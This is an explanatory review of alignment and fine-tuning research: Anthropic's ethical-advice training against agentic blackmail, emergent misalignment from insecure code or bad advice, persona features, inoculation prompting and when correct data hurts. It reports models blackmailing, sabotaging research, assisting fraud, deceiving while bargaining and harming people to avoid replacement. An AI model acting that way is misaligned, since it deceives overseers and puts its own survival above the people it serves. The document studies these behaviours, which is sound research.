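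Next they had the model produce the responses with an added instruction, such as one to be transparent and respect established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The responses still declined the unethical option, but they more often explained why. The best instruction lowered the rate to about 3%. The reasons appeared in the responses themselves because the model's separate reasoning mode was off for all of these examples.

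| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, declined | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, declined with better reasons | 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is the most surprising. In this dataset the dilemma belongs to a user, who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model only gives advice, with no tools and no stake in the outcome. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas that were much more like the test. The length and number of examples don't explain the differences among the datasets, because a subset of the comparisons came out much the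 same when Kutasov and colleagues limited every dataset to 8,000 conversations.

To produce the advice data, a model drafted and revised each user's question, then wrote an answer with an added instruction to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Finally, the model was given the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. In an ablation, skipping the revision of the questions raised the rate of misaligned actions to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewriting raised it to 19%, almost as high as with no added data.

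This is strong evidence that the answers matter more than the subject of the questions, but it doesn't show what in the answers matters. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the model learns more from the reasons for an action than from the action. Part of the result may instead be due to how unfamiliar the answers were to the model. The first set of refusals were the model's own ordinary responses, and it already declined most of the time, so training on them mostly repeated what it would have written anyway. Better reasons are less predictable, so they would have changed the model more. However, the answers without the final rewriting were also unfamiliar, because they came from an added instruction, and they had little effect, so unfamiliarity alone was not enough. The experiment did not vary the reasons and the unfamiliarity separately.

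To see whether the improvement went beyond the three tests, Kutasov and colleagues ran an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers many other kinds of misconduct. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Training on dilemmas like the test had nearly eliminated misconduct in the test but had not reduced it in the audit. Such training can therefore leave a developer worse off, because it removes a warning sign without fixing the problem. Anthropic had trained two released models this way. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never committed blackmail in the test but misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

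### Stories, documents and unused tools

The researchers traced the original failure to a gap in training. Almost all of the safety data for the Claude 4 models was conversations without tools, and this training did not generalise well to a model acting as an agent. Claude Sonnet 4 also sabotaged research much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had fallen back on expectations formed in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous machines. This idea is related to the persona accounts of why training on one task changes behaviour on others.

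Training on stories about AI systems that behave well may reduce misaligned behaviour. Researchers trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of such stories, none written to match the blackmail test or the other tests, and then on ordinary conversations. Misaligned actions fell significantly. A larger set of stories combined with documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The model learned the constitution's content better from the documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers.

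These gains also lasted through later training. The researchers used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness to train four versions of a smaller model, three of which had already learned from constitution documents. Those three stayed ahead. The researchers also added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to ordinary safety exercises, leaving the users' requests unchanged. The model never needed the tools, but it improved somewhat faster on the three agent tests. Even superficial variety in the training contexts seems to help a model apply what it has learned in new contexts.

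### Evidence that character training stays narrow

Lindsey (2026) is less encouraging about the same company's work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, he observes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the ethical advice result, but it suggests that the advice data was an exception, found after many attempts. Kutasov and colleagues describe going through many versions of their datasets, and they report the best of them.

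Training on documents had worked for Anthropic, but OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a failure with this kind of data in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason at length. On more realistic tests of chats and agents, a model trained on aligned documents scored about the same as one trained on misaligned documents.

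The later training may explain why the two companies' results differ. After training on its documents, Anthropic used reinforcement learning that rewarded the harmless behaviour the documents described. OpenAI followed its document training with reasoning training, which may have done little to reinforce what the model had learned from the documents. The models and documents also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

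A third set of results varied with the choice of model. Another OpenAI experiment had used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios, and the benefits spread to several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated it with public data. They trained for 100 steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 attempts per prompt. In the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the traits carried over to new subjects and other alignment tests, and the model better resisted prompts designed to make it play a harmful character. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that the training data was not good enough for those models, or that the newer ones had less room to improve.

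Good results on known tests are also weak evidence about failures nobody has tested for. A year after the original blackmail experiments, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four further kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### What separates data that spreads

In these cases, the resemblance between the training examples and a new task is a poor guide to how much the training changes behaviour on that task. Training on the refusals that most resembled Anthropic's tests changed the results least, while training on advice to users changed them a great deal. The content of the response appears to matter more. A goblin metaphor fits into almost any answer, and so does agreeing with the user. A reason such as "this would deceive the people I work for" applies to business, medicine and coding, while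 an unexplained refusal to sabotage a rival's boat inspections applies to few other situations.

For the new behaviour to last, the rest of the training must also not counteract it. Ordinary data did little to discourage mentions of goblins, and responses reused for training added more of them. In GPT-4o, the primary reward had limited sycophancy until other changes weakened that reward's influence. The effect of good training can also fade if later training neither repeats it nor gives the model occasion to use what it learned, which may have happened with the documents in OpenAI's midtraining experiment.

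Neither condition gives developers something they can measure before training. The published cases are also a biased sample, because companies write about side effects that users noticed and remedies that worked. Lindsey's remark is valuable partly because it covers the less memorable attempts, in which a model learned a trait for some conversations but did not show it in others.

This account suggests a remedy that Anthropic could test for the training it removed from Opus 4.8. The data would need to include situations in which the model detects a scam or wins a good price while telling the truth, and the reward would have to fall when the model lies, even if the lie makes money. A model that had learned to bargain by deceiving would then do badly on its training data.

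## Two explanations of why narrow training spreads

Training Claude on advice to users changed how it acted as an agent, and rewarding a playful personality led a model to mention goblins in unrelated answers. Researchers have two main explanations for why training spreads. One is that the examples are evidence about what kind of character is speaking, and the model adopts that character's other traits. The other is that training most affects prompts that produce internal activations similar to those the training data produces. The evidence for both comes mainly from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of deliberately bad examples makes a model broadly harmful. Neither explanation requires the data to be bad, so both also apply to correct examples.

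### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% on 48 others. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team chose the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting, but fixed the 48 in advance.

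Training on secure code did not have this effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a more informative control, in which the user asked for the vulnerable code as material for a security course. The model trained on the same code as before, but most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

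Fine-tuning on bad advice can also make a model broadly misaligned. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, slightly more so with the subtle ones, but fine-tuning it on the correct answers did not. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Many later studies use three datasets by Turner and colleagues, which contain harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. Even a 14-billion-parameter model trained on these can give misaligned answers 40% of the time and still write coherently.

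The size of the effect varies widely. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models with two seeds each, and only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length explained most of the apparent, almost immediate recovery of misaligned models after a few good examples. But the basic effect still appears with better controls. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment.

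### Examples as evidence about a character

The first explanation comes from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). During pretraining, a model learns to predict text by and about real people, fictional characters and AI systems, which requires some representation of how each of them would continue. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, whose replies the user sees. Training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt, so a developer can predict the example's effect by asking what that character is like.

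Bayes' rule shows how this could work. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, and with only two possible characters:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid x,y)}{P(\text{honest}\mid x,y)}=\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{honest})}\times\frac{P(y\mid x,\text{malicious})}{P(y\mid x,\text{honest})}$$

Suppose the malicious character starts with a probability of one in a thousand. When the user hasn't asked for insecure code, the malicious character writes it half the time and the honest one writes it 1% of the time. Each insecure example multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so after two examples the malicious character is 2.5 times as probable as the honest one. If the user has asked for insecure code, both characters would write it, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. This is how persona selection explains both the security-course control and inoculation prompting, in which developers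 add a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which inoculation prompting cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%.

Gradient training doesn't perform this calculation, and it changes the model more slowly. In the runs where misalignment appeared, Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't detect it for the first 1,000 to 4,600 examples, by which time the model had learned most of the coding task. Careless programmers also write insecure code, and they are more common than malicious ones, so adding a careless programmer as a third character could make the calculation favour carelessness. Persona selection doesn't specify the characters or their starting probabilities, so it is easier to apply after an experiment than before one.

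It does explain some surprising results with harmless data. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on bird names that were current in the 19th century but are now obsolete. The models then behaved more generally as if it were the 19th century, and could answer that the United States had 38 states. This fits the explanation because a speaker who uses those names probably lived when there were 38 states.

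### Signs of characters in the activations

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations. They compared how active 2.1 million features were before and after training on bad data, took the 1,000 whose activity had increased most, and added each one to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misbehaviour.

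The feature with the strongest effect was called "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. In ordinary text, the feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The size of the increase in its activation after fine-tuning distinguished all the misaligned models tested from all the aligned ones. References to a "bad boy persona" also appeared in the reasoning of some reasoning models that had learned bad behaviour through reinforcement learning.

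Training on bad advice also weakens features associated with the ordinary assistant. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), restoring just one of these features, normally most active at the start of the assistant's replies, brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

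All of these researchers found their features by studying models that were already misaligned. Nadaf instead looked for the character in Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same responses twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. The responses were identical, so the differences in activations had to come from the descriptions. These differences were similar across four subjects, and Nadaf combined them into a small set of directions.

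Removing those directions from the activations throughout training on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the original directions to the model's activations without fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is good causal evidence that a representation of the speaker is involved, though it comes from one model. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, so it may have removed the model's ability to represent a reckless speaker at all, not just its tendency to carry recklessness into other subjects.

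Other results fit poorly with the idea that a model adopts a single character who is bad in every way. Adding the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, which came from a different feature connected with sarcasm. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Domingues and colleagues scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and found that models with the same overall rate could differ widely in which kinds had increased. Each dataset might suggest a different character, but if we infer the character from a model's behaviour, we can't then claim that the character predicted that behaviour.

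The change may also affect every character the model can play. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked models to answer a morality questionnaire as 100 different people. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% after training on insecure code. Its answers in the same role also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente suggest that the model comes to represent characters more crudely, in addition to any shift towards a darker character. But training on secure code raised the share of extreme ratings to 48%, so more than half of the increase did not require harmful data.

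### The same fine-tuning with different reading beforehand

If examples are evidence about a character, their effect should depend on what the model has already learned about that character. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, each on a different set of synthetic documents about the assistant it would become. One set explained the assistant's taste in cheese by a preference for affordable things, and the other by a preference for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie.

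The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The cheese conversations fitted both values equally well, much as the refusal about blowing up a house fitted two rules. The earlier documents determined which value the model generalised to. The documents alone had some effect, but combining them with the cheese data had more.

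Li, Wichers and colleagues also tested the method in scenarios where an AI agent can harm people to avoid being replaced. They wrote documents explaining why the assistant shouldn't put its own survival first, then fine-tuned on simple conversations. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3 32B. When they skipped the documents and fine-tuned on responses that included written reasoning, misconduct fell only to 48% and 14%, respectively. With far more fine-tuning data, training without the documents worked as well in Qwen3, so the documents may matter most when there are few examples. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* uses a similar method on Gemini 3 Flash and reports that the traits carried over to unfamiliar situations, mainly because of the conversations.

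The content of the documents also mattered. When the documents only listed rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful act in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%. Giving reasons also helped in Anthropic's ethical advice data.

### Closeness to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that talk of evil personas makes an ordinary kind of generalisation seem mysterious. They propose that a model becomes most harmful on prompts that resemble its training prompts, and that a simple measurement before training can identify them:

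$$D(q)=1-\cos\left(h(q),\,\bar h_{\text{train}}\right)$$

Here $h(q)$ is the activation at the last token of prompt $q$, in one layer of the model before the harmful training, and $\bar h_{\text{train}}$ is the average activation for the training prompts. The distance $D$ is zero when the two point in the same direction.

Li, Dai and colleagues calculated this distance for 822 prompts from real users, all of which allowed a harmful answer. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or one of the three advice datasets, in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and had GPT-5.4 score the harmfulness of each reply. They then sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20. The closer groups received more harmful replies, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Before fine-tuning, the same models showed almost no correlation, at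 −0.07.

This is an impressive result for a measurement that uses no information about the trained model, but it applies to groups of prompts, not single ones. Averaging 20 scores removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If that variation is random, a correlation of about −0.72 between group averages corresponds to only about −0.22 between single prompts. Li, Dai and colleagues also report the best layer for each combination, although the pattern appeared in many layers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted the scores of individual questions from activations before fine-tuning and accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation. Their predictor did not use the distance to the training data, so some of its success may come from questions that tend to get harmful answers after any bad training.

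Open-ended questions leave more room for a harmful answer. For the three advice datasets, they were also closer to the training data, so an apparent effect of distance may partly be an effect of openness. The models trained on insecure code are better evidence about the effect of distance, because open-ended questions were not closer to their training data.

Li, Dai and colleagues then changed the format of the training data but kept its content. A question about taste in music, answered with "out-of-tune recorder solos", became a request for a program that returns the same phrase. Bad medical advice became code in a similar way, and insecure code became advice. Changing only the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The advice format, which is closer to the test questions, produced more misalignment than the code format. Persona selection can also explain this, since writing a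 program that returns a phrase reveals less about the writer's taste than saying the phrase does, but closeness to the test questions predicts it more directly.

### Directions that do not match

If every bad dataset brought out the same character, the resulting models should differ from the original in similar ways. The models trained on the three advice datasets do. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found that three components were among the five most important in all three fine-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. Restoring the original output of each version's top five components reduced misalignment from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance version, and by less in the medical one.

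The agreement seems to depend on the shared format. Li, Dai and colleagues calculated a "misalignment direction" for each of several models. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the cosine similarity was 0.77 between the medical and financial directions, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions. Removing the medical direction from the medical model lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

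Two directions can share a component even when their cosine similarity is near zero. If the shared component has length 1 and each direction also has an unrelated component of length 4, their similarity is 1/17, or about 0.06. The toxic persona feature could be such a shared component, since it was active after training on both code and advice. The rise to 15.3% is harder to explain, unless the insecure-code direction also contains something that protects against misalignment, like the assistant feature that OpenAI found. At a minimum, it isn't safe to use a direction from one dataset to repair a model trained on another.

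Li, Dai and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with openly telling a model to be evil. In four models trained on insecure code, harmfulness fell with distance, with an average correlation of −0.75. When the original models were given an evil system prompt instead, the average was only −0.08. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a complete switch to an evil persona. But the correlations with the evil prompt ranged from +0.69 in Gemma 3 to −0.66 in Olmo 3.1, where the prompt produced the same pattern as fine-tuning. Also, Marks and colleagues describe a change in how probable different traits are, which need not be complete or equal in every context.

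Misalignment is easier to explain by closeness when it appears only in contexts that resemble the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code diluted with examples of good behaviour. The models seemed aligned on standard questions but gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding.

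### What harmless training also changes

Many of these studies measure how far training moves a model, but harmless data can move it nearly as far as bad examples do. Nadaf measured the log-probability of misaligned answers to questions unrelated to the training data. Training on bad examples from four subjects raised it by 128.2 nats (natural-log units). Training on an equally large and varied mixture of harmless data raised it by 115.2 nats, 90% as much. Yet a judge found 26.9% of answers misaligned after training on the bad examples and only 1.0% after training on the harmless data.

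The two results are compatible because the harmless mixture also raised the probability of good answers, by about as much as the bad mixture did. The remaining 13 nats are also larger than they look, since they multiply the probability of a whole answer by about 440,000. A large change after bad training is therefore weak evidence for either explanation unless a matched harmless dataset produces a smaller change.

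Nadaf's comparison of intentions gave opposite results depending on the measure. On identical code, the first step of training moved the model slightly further towards misaligned answers when the request did not mention a security course. But after full training, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned without the course and 4.5% to 8.0% with it, the reverse of the original finding. This is a weak test because the model has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in which Schreiber and Goldstein saw a consistent effect from insecure code. Still, the best-known evidence for persona selection may not hold in smaller models.

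### Whether both can be true

The formula for a single training step contains two factors: the similarity $K(q',q)$ between a new prompt and a training prompt, and the gap between the training response and the model's prediction. Li, Dai and colleagues' distance is a rough stand-in for the similarity. It can indicate how strongly training will affect the answer to a prompt, but not whether that answer will become harmful, old-fashioned or pro-American, which depends on the training responses. Persona selection could explain why $K(q',q)$ can be high for two prompts on different subjects. If the model uses the same representation of the speaker to answer both, changing that representation for one changes the answer to the other.

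So the two explanations are compatible, and each covers results that the other doesn't predict. Distance from the training data wouldn't lead us to expect that a model trained on old bird names would say there are 38 states, or that identical conversations about cheese would give models different values. The steady decline in harm as prompts get further from the training data doesn't follow from persona selection. The distance explanation is also consistent with Anthropic's finding that the data most like its tests helped least, because Li, Dai and colleagues compared different prompts after the same training, whereas Anthropic compared training sets with different answers.

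Neither explanation fully accounts for why training a model on bad medical advice also changes its behaviour on other subjects. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, found that models can learn the narrow behaviour, but that the general behaviour is more stable and more efficient. In an earlier update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, they trained models to give bad advice only on medicine by penalising any change in their answers on other subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, and nothing in the data contradicts the general behaviour. Experts who answered a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result.

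Domingues and colleagues observe that the competing accounts are based on different data, models and training methods, so nobody has been able to test them against one another. Researchers could do so, as the cheese experiment suggests, by giving two copies of a model different documents about an assistant that gives wrong medical answers. One set would present the answers as exercises in which medical students have to find the mistakes, and the other would describe an assistant that doesn't care whether patients come to harm. The researchers would then train both copies on the same bad advice and train controls on correct answers to the same questions, using several seeds for each.

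Before the fine-tuning, the researchers would measure the distance from the medical data to a wide range of test prompts, separately in each copy because the documents might change the distances. Persona selection predicts that the copy with the indifferent assistant will become more harmful than the other on prompts at the same distance, while the distance explanation predicts that both will be equally harmful. If harm fell with distance in both copies but started higher in the one with the indifferent assistant, that would mean the model's picture of the speaker determines how strong the effect is, and distance determines how far it spreads.

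## When correct data should help, and when the model cannot use it

Fine-tuning on correct examples can make a model worse, sometimes at the skill the examples demonstrate. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, comes with solutions written by people. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B solved 92.5% of the test problems before fine-tuning on those solutions and 83.1% afterwards. Fine-tuning instead on the model's own solutions, using the first sampled solution to each problem that reached the right answer, raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%.

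### The argument that correct data cannot hurt

There is a good argument that this should not happen. A learner that made the best possible use of its data could always ignore an added example, so having the example could not make it worse on average. For a real model, the argument needs five premises:

- The added examples are right.
- They resemble the cases in which people will use the model, or the model can tell the sources apart.
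- The model learns the intended pattern from them and not an incidental one.
- Learning them displaces nothing.
- The test measures what the examples teach.

If all five hold, more data reduces uncertainty. Suppose a hospital wants to know its patients' average blood pressure, and readings vary with a standard deviation of 10 units. The average of 25 readings is typically off by $10/\sqrt{25} = 2$ units, and the average of 100 readings by 1 unit.

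Suppose 75 of the 100 readings come from a second hospital, whose patients average 4 units higher. Every reading is accurate, but the pooled average is 3 units too high for the first hospital, and the typical error of that average, including chance, is 3.2 units. The first hospital would have done better with its own 25 readings. If the two groups differed by only 2 units, the typical error would be 1.8, and pooling would help slightly. Recording where each reading came from would prevent the harm, because an analyst could then adjust for the difference.

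Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, study this trade-off in models that predict deaths in intensive care. They prove that adding a source moves the training data further from the test data if the source is further from the test data than the combined set is, by a margin that depends on the source's size. A greater distance raises the upper limit on the model's error, so accuracy may fall but does not have to. When all of one hospital's own records had been used, adding another hospital's records could help or hurt, depending on which of 11 hospitals supplied them.

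The premise about displacement fails if new facts disturb old ones, or if the mixture has a fixed size, so that each added example replaces another. The premise about the test can fail even when training works. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, for instance, training on mathematics examples produced more accurate answers than training on general instructions, but a judge preferred the answers produced by the general instructions. Whether the mathematics data was better depends on whether the developer cares more about accuracy or the judge's preferences.

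### More data, more error

Estimating an average involves one unknown number. With many unknowns, more data can hurt even when it all comes from the right source. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, shows this for a model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of $d$ inputs. The model has to learn the $d$ weights from $n$ examples, whose outputs contain random errors with variance $\sigma^2$. If the squares of the true weights add up to 1, the model's average squared error on new cases, beyond the unavoidable noise, is approximately:

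$$E(n) \approx \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{n}{d} + \sigma^2\,\dfrac{n}{d-n} & \text{if } n < d \\[2ex] \sigma^2\,\dfrac{d}{n-d} & \text{if } n > d \end{cases}$$

With 1,000 weights and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the outputs, the formula gives these values:

| Examples | Error beyond the noise |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 1.00 |
| 1,010 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 |

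A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1, so the model trained on 990 examples does no better than that. As the number of examples grows, the error falls, rises to a peak where there are as many examples as weights, and then falls again. Researchers call this pattern sample-wise double descent.

Two weights are enough to show where the peak comes from. Suppose their true values are 1 and 0. The first example has inputs 1 and 0 and output 1. Many pairs of weights fit it, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest, which is 1 and 0. The second example has inputs 1 and 0.1. Its true output is also 1, but it is measured as 1.1. The only pair of weights that fits both examples exactly is 1 and 1. The measurement error of 0.1 becomes an error of 1 in the second weight because the two examples differ by only 0.1 in the second input. With more examples than weights,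 usually no weights fit every example exactly, so the best fit is approximate and the measurement errors partly cancel.

The examples are real measurements, but the model learns their small errors, or noise, along with the pattern. Without the noise, its error would fall steadily as data accumulated. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) later confirmed the effect with a more exact analysis of how the error varies between samples. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) shows that well-tuned regularisation can reduce it. Regularisation here means penalising large weights, which stops the model from using very large weights to fit the noise.

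Double descent probably explains few fine-tuning failures, because fine-tuning starts from weights that already work and usually stops before the model fits every example exactly. Still, double descent shows that more data is not guaranteed to help.

### Added hospitals that create a shortcut

A more familiar problem arises when a model learns to recognise where its data came from. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on four public collections of chest X-rays, treating each collection as a hospital. For nine diagnostic labels, they compared models trained on data from one hospital with models trained on data from two, and tested both on data from both hospitals. Adding the second hospital therefore made the training data more like the test data.

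The researchers sorted the test images into four groups, by hospital and by whether the disease was present, and recorded accuracy for the group the model classified least accurately. Adding training data from a second hospital lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 cases (43%). When they held the total number of training images fixed, it fell in 51% of cases, so part of the benefit in the original comparison had come from having more images.

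The problem arises because a disease can be more common in one collection of images than in another. Fluid around the lungs appears in 40% of the images in one collection and 6% of those in another, so the odds are more than ten times as high in the first. A model trained on both can use the source of an image as evidence of disease without examining the lungs. The source is easy to recognise, as a network could tell two of the hospitals from the other two with 99.6% accuracy using a patch of just 8 by 8 pixels.

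This shortcut helps the model classify sick patients at the hospital where the disease is common and healthy patients at the hospital where it is rare, but it hurts accuracy for everyone else. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for the patients whom the shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others. Because the correlation between hospital and disease is real, using it can still raise average accuracy, which may be why an earlier study that measured averages found that pooling helped.

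Compton and colleagues tried to remove the correlation by discarding healthy images from the hospital with less disease until the rates matched. This improved on simple pooling in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had hurt, but the two-hospital model beat the one-hospital model in only 33 of those. In the 61 cases where pooling had helped, discarding images made the model worse 26 times, probably because it removed useful data.

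Fine-tuning mixtures can have the same structure. If refusals come from one source and helpful answers from another, any difference between the sources, such as prompt length or layout, can become a cue for refusing.

### Solutions the model would not have written

GSM8K's original solutions don't obviously contain such a shortcut. They are correct and cover the same kind of problem as the test. *Know When You're Wrong* attributes the harm from training on them to the difference between their reasoning and the model's own. This gap between how the training responses are written and how the model would write them is called a distribution mismatch. Because of it, a response that is excellent for a human reader can be a poor training example for a particular model.

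Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, recruited former mathematics competition contestants to write detailed solutions to 50 hard problems. After training on these, the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B solved 5.5% of a set of 256 competition problems, about the same as with 20 examples in its prompt. After training on a reasoning model's solutions to the same 50 problems, which were only slightly longer than the human ones, it solved 19.3%. The volunteers revised their work three times, adding special cases and phrases such as "But wait...", and the results got slightly worse. Having a language model edit the final version raised the score to between 8% and 10%.

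The best source of solutions depends on the model being trained. The reasoning model's solutions did not produce the same improvement in smaller models from the same family. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained several reasoning models on the same 1,000 solutions from an outside source. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 59.3% to 51.4% for Qwen3-4B but rose by 3 to 6 percentage points for three models derived from DeepSeek-R1. The solutions may have suited those three models better, though most of the three also started with lower scores and had more room to improve.

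Training data from a stronger teacher model can make a student model worse. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) compares data from two open models, used to train a 12.7-billion-parameter student. The student's score on a coding benchmark started at 51.8%. It rose to 63.7% with data from a 36-billion-parameter model but fell to 33.9% with data from a 120-billion-parameter model. The paper suggests that the larger teacher's reasoning may have been too complex and too unlike the student's. The two datasets may also have differed in other ways that affected the scores.

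### Wrong answers with useful steps

If familiarity matters this much, a familiar solution with a mistake might be a better training example than a correct but unfamiliar one. To test this in *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2 27B attempt problems many times and sorted its solutions by whether the final answer was right. They trained smaller models on the solutions with right answers, on those with wrong answers, or on human solutions. They then tested the models on GSM8K, competition mathematics (MATH), programming (MBPP) and Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target.

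| Test | Model trained | Human solutions | Gemma 27B, wrong answers | Gemma 27B, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma 2 2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| GSM8K | Gemma 2 2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| MBPP | Gemma 2 2B | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28% | 45% | 47% |
| Countdown | Gemma 2 2B | none available | 16% | 36% |

On the three tests with human solutions, the wrong answers from Gemma 27B gave better results. The margin on MATH is small but appeared consistently over five seeds. The three kinds of data averaged 16.2%, 18.3% and 22.3%, with standard deviations below one point. Qwen2.5 1.5B, which already solved 53% of the MATH problems, gained little or nothing on that test from any of the data.

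Solutions with wrong final answers often contain good reasoning. One problem asks how many ways a student can choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. The correct answer is nine. One of Gemma 27B's solutions divides the problem into the right three cases but miscounts two of them and gets 15. Another counts the same case three times and gets nine by luck. An automatic checker would discard the first solution and keep the second. Chandra and colleagues read ten solutions with right answers and ten with wrong answers. They found flawed reasoning in four of those with right answers, and only minor problems in six of those with wrong answers.

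Familiarity alone is not enough, though. Gemma 2 2B's own wrong solutions should have been the most familiar to it, yet it scored only 15% on MATH after training on them, lower than after training on the human solutions. Part of the benefit of the 27B model's mistakes must therefore come from the larger model's greater skill.

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) repeats the comparison with other models and finds that, across several teachers and students, training on long solutions with wrong answers remains competitive with training on correct ones. Models trained on the two kinds of solution also resemble each other internally much more than they resemble the original model, which suggests that they learned much the same way of reasoning.

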